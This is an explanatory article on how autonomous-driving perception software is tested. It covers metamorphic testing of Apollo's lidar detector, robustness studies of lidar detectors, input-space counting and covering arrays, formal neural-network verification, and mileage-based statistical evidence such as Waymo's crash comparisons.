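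People can't label scenes as fast as cars record them. The Velodyne HDL-64E, the lidar used to record the public KITTI dataset, produces more than a million points a second. KITTI's test set contains 3,769 sweeps with nearly 20,000 labelled objects, and a lidar that turns ten times a second records that many sweeps in just over six minutes. Testers also want to alter recorded scenes, for example by adding rain or moving a car, and someone may have to label each altered scene again. *LiRTest* (2022), which introduces a tool for altering lidar data, calls manual collection and labelling prohibitively expensive. Testers call this shortage of correct answers the oracle problem.

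Hiring more people to label objects in the sensor data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because nobody can recognize a pedestrian from the 3 or 4 lidar points she returns at 100 metres. A written specification that gave the correct output for every such case would have to include most of what a human driver knows.

### Why random inputs reveal crashes but not missed pedestrians

Software testers often use a fuzzer, a program that tests software on random or partly random inputs that it generates. A fuzzer can run millions of tests unattended because it checks only for failures it can detect without knowing the correct output, such as crashes and freezes.

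A fuzzer that checks only for crashes would pass a calculator that returns 3 for 1 + 1. It would also pass a detector that misses a pedestrian, because the detector still returns a valid list of objects. The fuzzer would not flag any missed pedestrians, even if it ran every sweep from a year of driving through the detector.

### Checking one output against another

Metamorphic testing runs the software on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. Suppose an engineer testing a program that calculates sines doesn't know the sine of 1.2 but knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. If the program returns 0.93 for 1.2 and 0.91 for π − 1.2, at least one result is wrong, although she can't tell which.

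In general, the tester takes an input x and applies a change T to get a follow-up input T(x). She runs the software f on both and checks a relation between f(x) and f(T(x)), called a metamorphic relation. For the sine program, T(x) is π − x and the relation is equality. For a search engine, T might add a second search term, and every result of the new search should also appear in the results of the original. A computer can generate the follow-up inputs and check the relation, so the tester can use unlabelled recordings. An hour of lidar data at ten sweeps per second provides 36,000 sweeps to use as x.

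Researchers have used several such relations to test driving systems. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes DeepTest, which changes the lighting or weather in a camera image and looks for inconsistent behaviour in the driving model. Other tools add objects to recorded scenes, according to *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025). The tester knows where each new object is because she placed it.

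People have to think of these relations, which takes time. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to derive them from local traffic rules.

A relation can also be subtly wrong. Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland tested drone software by rotating the simulated world. They expected the drone to fly the same way whichever direction the scene faced, but it had trouble landing in some orientations. The researchers had rotated every object except the sun, so the scenes were not equivalent, and a shadow sometimes fell on the landing pad. The test still exposed a real weakness, which the team fixed with a vision sensor that was less sensitive to light.

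### Adding points that the software should ignore

Zhou and Sun (2019) applied metamorphic testing to the lidar module of Baidu's Apollo. Apollo uses a detailed map to mark the road surface and junctions as its region of interest. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, a filter removes background objects by discarding the points outside this region. A neural network then groups the remaining points into objects, and another step draws a box around each one.

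This design implies a simple relation. Let A be a lidar frame (one sweep), and let A′ be the same frame with a few extra points outside the region of interest. If O and O′ are the sets of objects that the software finds in A and A′, then

O ⊆ O′

which means that every object in O must also be in O′. A speck of dust beside the road should not make a pedestrian on the road disappear.

Zhou and Sun used road data that Baidu's engineers recorded in September 2017. They drew 1,000 frames at random, each normally containing more than 100,000 points. They ran Apollo on each frame, scattered 10 extra points at random outside the region of interest, and ran it again. They repeated the experiment with 100 and 1,000 extra points, for a total of 6,000 runs. Each new point had a random height within the frame's existing range and a reflected intensity generated in a similar way.

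| Points added | Share of a 100,000-point frame | Pairs in which objects went missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 0.1% | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1% | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

In one frame, adding 10 points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. In another, adding 1,000 points made three cars disappear. Apollo sorted objects into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown, and the added points caused it to miss some objects of each type.

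These percentages understate how often Apollo broke the relation. To keep the check simple, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of objects in each pair of outputs. If the extra points made Apollo stop detecting a cyclist and report a car that wasn't there, the count stayed the same and the pair passed.

They reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Apollo's perception team confirmed the error on 19 March, writing, "It might happen." The team suggested fine-tuning the models with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing examples to the training data.

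### Reliance on data outside the road

If Apollo's filter had removed every added point, the network would have received the same data both times, and the outputs could have differed only through random variation between runs. That variation might explain a few of the 27 cases with 10 added points, but it could hardly explain the rise to 335 cases with 1,000. Apollo's output therefore depended on points that its specification treats as background.

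The test does not show how those points affected the output. The filter may have let some of them through, or an earlier step may have used the whole frame. Baidu's suggestion to retrain the neural network on extra points is some evidence that the points reach the network, because retraining can only help if they do. An engineer could check by logging the points that leave the filter.

Other methods could easily have missed this dependence. An engineer who trusted the specification would draw a heat map only for points on the road, and 10 stray points among 100,000 are almost impossible to see on a display. Zhou and Sun found the dependence because they tested a claim that the designers had assumed was true.

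### Errors within the lidar's stated accuracy

Besides extra points, lidar data can contain distance errors that vary while the road stays the same. Manufacturers' specifications give errors of 2 to 10 centimetres for common lidars working normally. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2025) presents SORBET, a tool that introduces errors of this size and measures how the detections change.

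SORBET tested PointPillars, three other research detectors published between 2019 and 2023, and the lidar network from version 5.5 of Apollo. It made 15 altered versions of each of KITTI's 3,769 test frames. In some versions it moved points by up to 2 centimetres, the smallest error in the specifications. In others it removed one point in 10,000, or deleted 60% of the points on each object, roughly the loss an earlier experiment found when a black surface replaced a white one. None of these changes alters what is on the road, so the original KITTI labels still apply.

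The table shows the change in the number of detected objects as a percentage of the number each detector found in the unaltered data. Pham and colleagues drew the 2-centimetre shifts from three different random distributions, and the table gives the largest of the three results. The figures for removing one point in 10,000 come from their 2024 preprint, *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*.

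| Detector | Objects found in unaltered data | All points shifted by up to 2 cm | One object point in 10,000 removed | 60% of object points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 13,296 | 9.6 | 0 | 20.8 |
| PointRCNN | 13,047 | 17.5 | 0.1 | 23.5 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11,908 | 6.4 | 0 | 15.0 |
| TED | 13,064 | 3.1 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Apollo 5.5 | 9,777 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 20.1 |

The preprint describes the 17.5% figure for PointRCNN in one passage as a change in the number of detected objects, and in another as the share of objects that either vanished or changed greatly in position or size. The final paper keeps the first description, which matches its results, a difference of 2,285 objects out of 13,047.

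Some of the 2,285 cars and people counted as lost may still have been in the output. KITTI counts a car as detected only if the detector's box and the labelled box overlap by at least 70%, measured as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. In the unaltered data, the average overlap was between 70% and 80%, so many boxes were close to the limit. A small shift that reduces a car's overlap from 71% to 69% would hardly affect a planner, but the car would count as lost.

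When SORBET shifted all the points by 2 centimetres, at most 1.7% of TED's boxes and 19.1% of PointRCNN's moved by more than 10 centimetres. Pham and colleagues also report that a box typically moves by five to eight times the shift. This figure is less informative because, according to the preprint, it is the median for only the boxes that moved by more than 10 centimetres, which is already five times the shift.

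When SORBET shifted only the points on objects and drew the shifts from a uniform distribution, three of the five detectors showed no change. Shifts drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the same 2-centimetre limit changed 391 of PointPillars' detections. The paper's explanation is that the detectors' boxes are imprecise and that points outside an object also matter, but this applies equally to both distributions, so it does not explain the difference.

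### What removing two points does

According to the paper's abstract, removing as few as two points can noticeably reduce detection. Almost all of the effect was in Apollo, which lost or changed 245 detections. PointRCNN's total changed by 17, but its results already vary by four to seven objects when it processes the same data twice. The other three detectors showed no change.

Apollo is sensitive because it combines the confidence scores of all the points in a region and discards the region if the result is too low. Suppose the software averages the scores, requires an average of at least 0.5, and finds five points on a distant cyclist with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.52, so it reports the cyclist. Without the first point, the average falls to about 0.43, and it no longer reports the cyclist.

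Deleting 60% of an object's points reduced detections far more, but this result is harder to call a fault because a dark car returns less information. Even an excellent detector would miss some dark cars that it would have detected if they were white. TED performed best, which Pham and colleagues attribute to its use of additional depth information. The version they tested also had an easier task than some of the other detectors because it detected only cars, which are larger than people and return more points.

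Retraining, as Baidu had suggested, helped with small errors. Pham and colleagues retrained three of the detectors on a mixture of one third original frames and two thirds altered ones. With 2-centimetre shifts across the frame, the change in detections shrank by 0.8% to 10.6%, depending on the detector. But after retraining on objects with missing points, the detectors found 4.4% to 5.1% fewer objects in unaltered data.

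SORBET covers lidars that are working normally, but people can also interfere with sensors deliberately. According to *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026), few studies have examined how well lidar-only detectors withstand such interference, and those studies cover only older models.

### From a shifted box to a wrong prediction

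A small error in an object's position can grow when the system predicts where the object will go. Suppose a predictor calculates speed from two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, and one of them is wrong by 10 centimetres. The speed is then wrong by 1 metre per second, and the predicted position three seconds later is wrong by about 3 metres. If both positions are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the speed is still correct. Real predictors use a longer history of positions, which reduces such errors.

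Pham and colleagues fed the position errors they had measured in Apollo's detections to two predictors. The first was Trajectron++, a research model, which they ran on 150 scenes from nuScenes. On average, its predicted paths moved about as far as the errors. In the top 1% of cases, a sideways error of 5 centimetres in every frame moved the path by 5 centimetres, but the same error in every third frame moved the end of the path by 16 centimetres, as the cancellation would suggest.

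The most dramatic figure, 9.77 metres, also comes from the top 1% of cases. The test imitated a missed detection by keeping an object at its previous position for one frame. nuScenes labels objects every half second, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 metres between labels. The test therefore gave the predictor a very large position error, and its result is little guide to the effect of 2-centimetre shifts.

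Apollo's own predictor was tested in a simulator in a single situation, with another car driving alongside in the next lane. On average, errors moved its predictions sideways by less than 0.3 metres. In the top 1% of cases, a constant sideways error of 6 centimetres moved the end of the predicted path by 1.14 metres. A car in the middle of its lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so Apollo would have predicted that it would cross the line. An error in every third frame had a smaller effect than a constant one, whereas in Trajectron++ it had a larger effect.

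Apollo sometimes stopped briefly for no reason, but its planned path stayed the same. Pham and colleagues accept that harm is not guaranteed, because the system revises its predictions and plans so often. *ADPerf* (2025) describes a tool that makes realistic changes to lidar point clouds, which can also increase the time Apollo needs to detect objects.

### What a test result proves

Software has a fault if it breaks a relation that should always hold, and testers can show this without labeling the scene. Relations that allow some tolerance give less certain results. For example, the steering angle should stay similar when the light changes, but testers have to decide how much difference to allow. A stricter limit catches more dangerous errors but also flags more harmless variations.

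Passing the test proves much less. A detector that never reports any objects always satisfies O ⊆ O′, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A detector that misses the same pedestrian in both frames also passes. A driving model that brakes for crosswalks instead of people passes too if the test changes only the lighting. Testers can catch more of these errors by using many relations, but each relation covers only the kind of change that somebody thought of.

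The rate of violations is also a poor guide to danger on the road. Zhou and Sun counted a car that the software stopped detecting the same way whether it was directly ahead or parked far behind. They suggest that their added points could represent airborne particles or sensor noise, but real dust and spray gather in clouds rather than spreading evenly around a car. Both studies tested old software, and a current robotaxi combines lidar with other sensors that may still detect an object missed using lidar alone.

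Tracking may recover an object that the detector loses for a moment. Apollo has a tracking step after the steps that Zhou and Sun tested, and it can use earlier sweeps to keep an object in the system's record. If a detector lost a pedestrian in 2.7% of sweeps, and each loss were independent of the others, the chance of losing her in five given consecutive sweeps, or half a second, would be about 1 in 70 million. But a cloud of dust lasts much longer than that, so the losses would tend to occur in consecutive sweeps. To find out how often an object stays lost long enough to matter, testers would have to apply realistic noise to whole sequences of sweeps and run the tracker as well.

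## Why no one can test every possible input

Metamorphic relations let a computer check a detector on unlabelled data, but a driving system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, whether an engineer counts raw sensor data or road situations. By contrast, a small program that takes one 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all in a fraction of a second.

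### Counting images

A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 2,073,600 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 6,220,800 numbers. At 8 bits each, every number can take 256 values, so the number of possible images is

256^6,220,800 = 2^49,766,400 ≈ 10^14,981,179

That number has about 15 million digits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested a trillion images a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10^110 images.

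This is the count for one camera at one moment. Each extra image multiplies the count, so the number of digits grows in proportion to the number of images. If the 13 cameras in Waymo's sixth-generation suite all had this resolution and took ten images a second, the number of possible one-second recordings would have nearly two billion digits, before counting lidar and radar. The sequence matters because driving systems use earlier readings to track objects.

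### Counting scenarios

Engineers can also count scenarios, which are road situations described by parameters such as the speed of the car ahead, the distance to a pedestrian and the height of the sun. With 20 parameters and 10 values for each, there are 10^20 scenarios. A computer that simulated a million of them every second would need about 3 million years to run them all. A computer a thousand times faster would need about 3,000 years, but adding three more parameters would bring the time back to about 3 million.

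Testing ten values per parameter also leaves wide gaps. Ten evenly spaced speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second are more than 3 metres per second apart, and a car that behaves well at 10 and 13.3 might still fail at 12. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about software that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. A chart of its advice at many sampled positions can look consistent even if the advice is wrong somewhere between them.

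Parameters that change during a scenario increase the count much faster. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives a deliberately simple example with two cars, one of which uses adaptive cruise control. At each of 201 moments, the other car can be in normal or sport mode and can accelerate or brake by any amount within a range. The choice of mode alone allows 2^201 sequences, or about 3 × 10^60.

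The driving system's own actions also change what its sensors record next. If the car brakes half a second earlier, its cameras record a pedestrian from farther away, and the detector may give her a different label. Suppose the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate every half second. After ten seconds, it could have followed any of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of actions. It follows only one of them in each run, and a software update may cause it to follow a different one and receive inputs that the old version never received.

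This feedback sometimes helps the car. Tuncali and colleagues point out that such systems tolerate some errors by design, so an image that fools the detector does not necessarily cause a crash.

### Whether the impossible images matter

Nearly all of the 10^14,981,179 possible images look like the static on an untuned television. No working camera will ever record them, so a detector's response to them hardly matters. The number of possible images is therefore a poor measure of how much testing a car needs.

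But there are still far too many realistic images to test. In a single photograph of a street, electronic noise in the camera can easily shift any of the 6,220,800 numbers up or down by one level, which nobody would notice. Each number can stay the same, rise or fall, so the photograph has about 3^6,220,800 versions, a number with nearly 3 million digits. A working camera pointed at that street could produce any of them.

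Nobody knows exactly which images a car's camera could produce. A program that sorted possible images from impossible ones would need a list of everything that can appear on a road, including a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights or a person in a dinosaur costume. Recorded driving can't provide that list because it contains only what somebody has already driven past. Some images that look like noise are also possible, because lenses crack and cables fail.

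### How ordinary software testing avoids the problem

All versions of the street photograph show the same street, so perhaps a tester can try one and skip the rest. Testers of ordinary software routinely do this with groups of similar inputs.

Suppose a ticket program charges nothing for children under 5, half price from 5 to 15, and full price from 16. A tester tries one age from each group instead of every age, then adds 4, 5, 15 and 16 because programmers often make mistakes at the edges. She can also read the code to confirm that every age from 5 to 15 goes through the same instructions. The same methods work for the hand-written parts of a driving system. For example, a tester could have tried values just below and just above Uber's limit for emergency braking.

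A trained detector has no written instructions for dark coats or wet roads, but its inputs still fall into groups. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For any given input, each unit is either on or off, and all inputs that produce the same on-off pattern go through the same linear formula. But n units allow up to 2^n patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for a tiny network with 300 units. Many of those patterns can never occur, but nobody has a list of the ones that do, and a pattern doesn't correspond to anything a tester would recognize, such as "pedestrian at night". Even within one pattern, the formula's result can cross the threshold between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", so testing one input doesn't show how the detector will classify the rest of the group.

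The tester can still group inputs by what people see in them, but the detector may not treat the members of a group alike. Pham and colleagues found with Apollo that removing two lidar points can change a detection. Camera networks can be just as sensitive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three networks that recognize traffic signs, two of which label more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The networks' developers, Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, chose three photographs for each network. For each photograph, the question was whether the network's label would stay the same if every pixel value could shift by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels, which makes 45 cases.

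In 36 of the 45 cases, the best program in the competition found an altered photograph that changed the label, and no program could prove that the label was stable in any of the cases. Each photograph was used in five cases, so at least eight of the nine photographs had such a failure. Random noise would produce these altered photographs far less often than a program that searches for them. The networks use weights of only +1 or −1 to save computing power, which may make them more fragile than a robotaxi's detector.

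### Testing every pair of conditions

If a tester can't rely on groups, she can try to test fewer combinations. Most failures may depend on only one or two conditions, such as darkness and a wet road, whatever the values of the other 18 parameters. She would then only need tests that together include every pair of values from different parameters.

With three conditions that have two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair.

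| Test | Light | Road | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day | Dry | Walking |
| B | Day | Wet | Cycling |
| C | Night | Dry | Cycling |
| D | Night | Wet | Walking |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. But the tests would miss a failure that occurs only with a cyclist on a wet road at night, because the failure needs three conditions at once.

Testers call such a table a covering array. *TestifAI* (2026) defines it as a minimal set of tests that covers every combination of values for any t parameters. In the example with 20 parameters and 10 values each, any two parameters have 100 pairs of values. One test contains only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. The number stays small because each test also covers one pair of values for each of the other 189 pairs of parameters. Covering all triples takes at least 1,000 tests. Actual covering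 arrays are somewhat larger than these minimums because some combinations are repeated, but covering all pairs still takes only a few hundred tests, compared with 10^20 for every possible input.

The saving is useful only if most failures involve few interacting conditions. The best-known evidence comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failure reports for several kinds of program, including a web browser and the software in medical devices. About three quarters of the browser's failures and nearly all of the medical devices' failures required only one or two conditions. No failure in their data required more than six.

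Software that controls machines may be different. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports tests of the method on train control software into which researchers had inserted faults. On average, tests covering every pair of values found 52% of the faults, those covering every triple found 57%, and those covering every combination of four found only 60%. These percentages may not apply to real programming mistakes. The researchers suggest that also varying the timing of inputs might find more faults. Timing would matter for cars too, because a driving system's response depends on what it has already tracked.

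### Whether few conditions interact in perception

To use a covering array on a detector, a tester must first choose the parameters. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes the usual approach in machine learning, which treats a model's input features as the parameters.

For a camera image, the parameters could be the pixel values, but covering every pair of their values would be pointless. Any two of the image's 6,220,800 numbers have 65,536 possible pairs of values. Three million images of random noise would almost certainly cover every pair for every two numbers, but none of them would show a pedestrian. A shape looks like a person because of how thousands of pixels are arranged, so at the pixel level almost every interesting failure involves thousands of parameters.

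The parameters therefore have to describe the scene, for example the light, the person's clothing and the distance. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one group that identified the key factors for a lane detector and generated tests that covered their combinations. Pairs of conditions clearly matter in perception, as Cao and colleagues found for long distance and few lidar points. It is much less clear whether larger combinations rarely matter. *TestifAI* notes that researchers have mostly used combinatorial methods in deep learning to make tests more diverse, without modelling how interactions affect a network's behaviour.

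Even if pairs were all that mattered, one test per pair would not be enough. In ordinary software, a fault that depends on two settings usually appears whenever both are present. But a detector might miss people in the pair "dark coat, night" 5% of the time, depending on the pose, the background and other details that nobody listed as parameters. A single test of that pair would have a 95% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the tester would need 59 different scenes with the same pair.

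The Tempe crash shows how much pairwise testing depends on the list of parameters. If Uber's testers had included "pushing a bicycle" as one kind of pedestrian and "away from a crosswalk" as one kind of location, every set of pairwise tests would have contained a person pushing a bicycle across the open road. That test might well have exposed the fault. But a list based on the same assumptions as Uber's design would have left out jaywalkers.

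Pairwise tests take so little effort that a developer has few reasons to skip them, but passing them is weak evidence that a detector is safe.

### Proving a property for infinitely many inputs

Formal verification replaces testing with mathematical proof. An engineer states a property, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that it holds for every input in a region or to find an input that violates it.

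For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every input x′ that satisfies

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i

where xᵢ is the i-th number in the input. In other words, no single pixel value may change by more than δ, but all of them may change at once. For an image of only 52 by 52 pixels, letting each value move by one level allows about 3^8,112 images, a number with nearly 3,900 digits. One proof covers all of them, along with the infinitely many fractional values in between.

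A verifier checks many inputs at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network receives x₁, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit calculates a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), so a lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Another calculates b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the score for "pedestrian" is a − b, these ranges place it between 0 and 0.8. If the network reports a pedestrian only when the score is above 0.1, the verifier can't prove from these ranges that the network will always report one.

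The method causes the failure because its ranges don't account for a and b both depending on x₁. Since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are positive throughout the region, the score is exactly 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. A verifier that tracks the formulas can therefore complete the proof. When a unit could be on or off, the verifier can bound both cases with one looser formula or solve each case separately.

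### Why verification can take too long

Splitting on every one of n units produces up to 2^n cases. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also give fast solutions to a large family of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Their proof turns one of those hard problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a neural network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to find out whether any choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

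y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value y is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network calculates "not r" as 1 − r, and its last layer adds the y values. For a formula with n clauses, the sum reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. Anyone who could quickly decide whether such a network ever outputs n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

The inputs must also be at or very near 0 or 1, but the paper's condition for ensuring this is too weak because it also allows 0.5. Sälzer and Lange corrected the proof in 2021, so the result still holds.

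NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, but Reluplex often needed to split on only about 10% of them before the rest were settled. It was still slow, taking about four and a half days in total to check one property on 41 networks and running out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Four verifiers also settled all 100 questions about networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

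### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2026, performed on ACAS Xu and some of the competition's other networks. "Refuted" means that it found an input that violates the property.

| Network | Weights | Input | Property | Proved | Refuted | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 numbers | Advice follows given rules | 139 | 47 | 186 |
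| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 32 × 32 image | Same label if pixels change by 1 level | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 32 × 56 image | Same label if the camera moves slightly | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 image | Same label if pixels change by 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | – | 52 × 52 image | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 72 |
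| VGG16 | 138 million | 224 × 224 image | Same label if chosen pixels change | 18 | 0 | 18 |

VGG16 is an image classifier of realistic size, so a large number of weights does not by itself make a network impossible to verify. YOLO is closest to what a car needs because it is a detector. But the competition's version has a much smaller core than the original, and a 1,920 by 1,080 image has more than 750 times as many pixels as that version takes as input. The property being verified also allows false boxes, as long as one correct box remains.

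The regions these proofs cover are tiny. In MetaRoom, a typical case covers a camera movement of 0.01 millimetres in either direction, or a turn of 0.00025°. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 0.01 millimetres in half a millionth of a second. Covering one metre of forward movement would take 50,000 such proofs, even if nothing else in the scene changed.

ACAS Xu allows much larger regions because its five inputs have a plain meaning: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Katz and colleagues could write down a rule for a whole class of encounters, such as those in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast. Using Reluplex, they proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in those encounters. Nobody can write a similar rule for "every image that contains a pedestrian", because no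 known set of limits on pixel values separates those images from the rest. Engineers have to start from a labelled photograph and prove something about the images close to it. If the network mislabels the photograph, a proof of robustness only shows that it gives the same wrong label to every image in the region.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2 levels out of 255, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that such changes would not alter the label for 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, about 5% of 60,000 verification questions remained unresolved after 1,000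 seconds each.

Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best proved 123. ACT may be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team assembled this set of cases and removed most of those with known violations, which makes false proofs hard to catch. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

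Because there is no definition of a realistic image, one of the competition's tasks uses a neural network to generate the images. This generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and it produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance, as seen from the car behind. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance while all five inputs vary within small ranges, so each proof covers infinitely many pictures that resemble a road. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and found violations in 12. The pictures are at most 64 pixels wide, and a proof covers only those the generator can draw, which are unlikely to include a lorry loaded with traffic lights if the generator was trained on ordinary traffic.

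## What miles driven on the road can and cannot prove

Developers can't test every input, but they can sample inputs by driving. A car on public roads meets each kind of situation about as often as it occurs there. Engineers can then calculate a crash rate by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven, without listing the situations in advance or knowing the correct output for any image.

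The size of the input space then stops mattering, just as the size of a country's population doesn't matter to a pollster. A thousand people are enough to estimate the opinion of the whole country, because precision depends on how many people the pollster asks. But a poll that size is useless for studying a group that makes up one person in a million, and fatal crashes are much rarer than that per mile.

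### How many miles without a failure

Let F be the probability that a car fails in any given mile, and let R = 1 − F be the probability that it completes the mile safely. If what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next, the chance of n safe miles in a row is Rⁿ. Suppose a developer wants to claim with confidence C that its cars are at least as reliable as R. The safe record must be so long that cars with a reliability of only R would have had a chance of just 1 − C of producing it. That gives Rⁿ = 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

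n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organization, applied this formula to US road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(R) is almost exactly −F when F is this small. The required distance is therefore about 3/F, or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it.

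A single death during those miles raises the total distance required to about 435 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of at most one death. With two deaths, the required distance is about 580 million miles.

### Estimating a rate and beating human drivers

A failure-free record gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, engineers have to observe failures. If they observe x failures, chance typically changes the count by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and be involved in about 96 deaths, before engineers could estimate its death rate that precisely.

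To show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, engineers need enough miles to distinguish its failure rate λ from the human rate H:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The test uses 1.645 to limit the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and 0.842 to give a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. If the fleet's death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, the test takes about 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but then the safer fleet has only a 50% chance of passing.

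| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to show the difference. If it were 80% lower, about 580 million miles would be enough, because the fleet would probably have no more than two deaths in that distance.

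In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the general argument that testing cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. Their standard example was the aircraft requirement of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/F rule, demonstrating that takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody can show to that precision that the programs fail independently.

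The death rate for human driving is a less strict standard than the aircraft limit. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the rate the aircraft limit allows. A company with thousands of cars on the road can collect 3.7 million hours of driving.

### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes on surface streets in those areas with the number human drivers would have over the same distance, counting crashes regardless of fault. The crash counts in the table were calculated from the differences Waymo published between its crashes and the human number. The 95% intervals were calculated with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, as if the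 human crash rate were known exactly.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because it rests on three events, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

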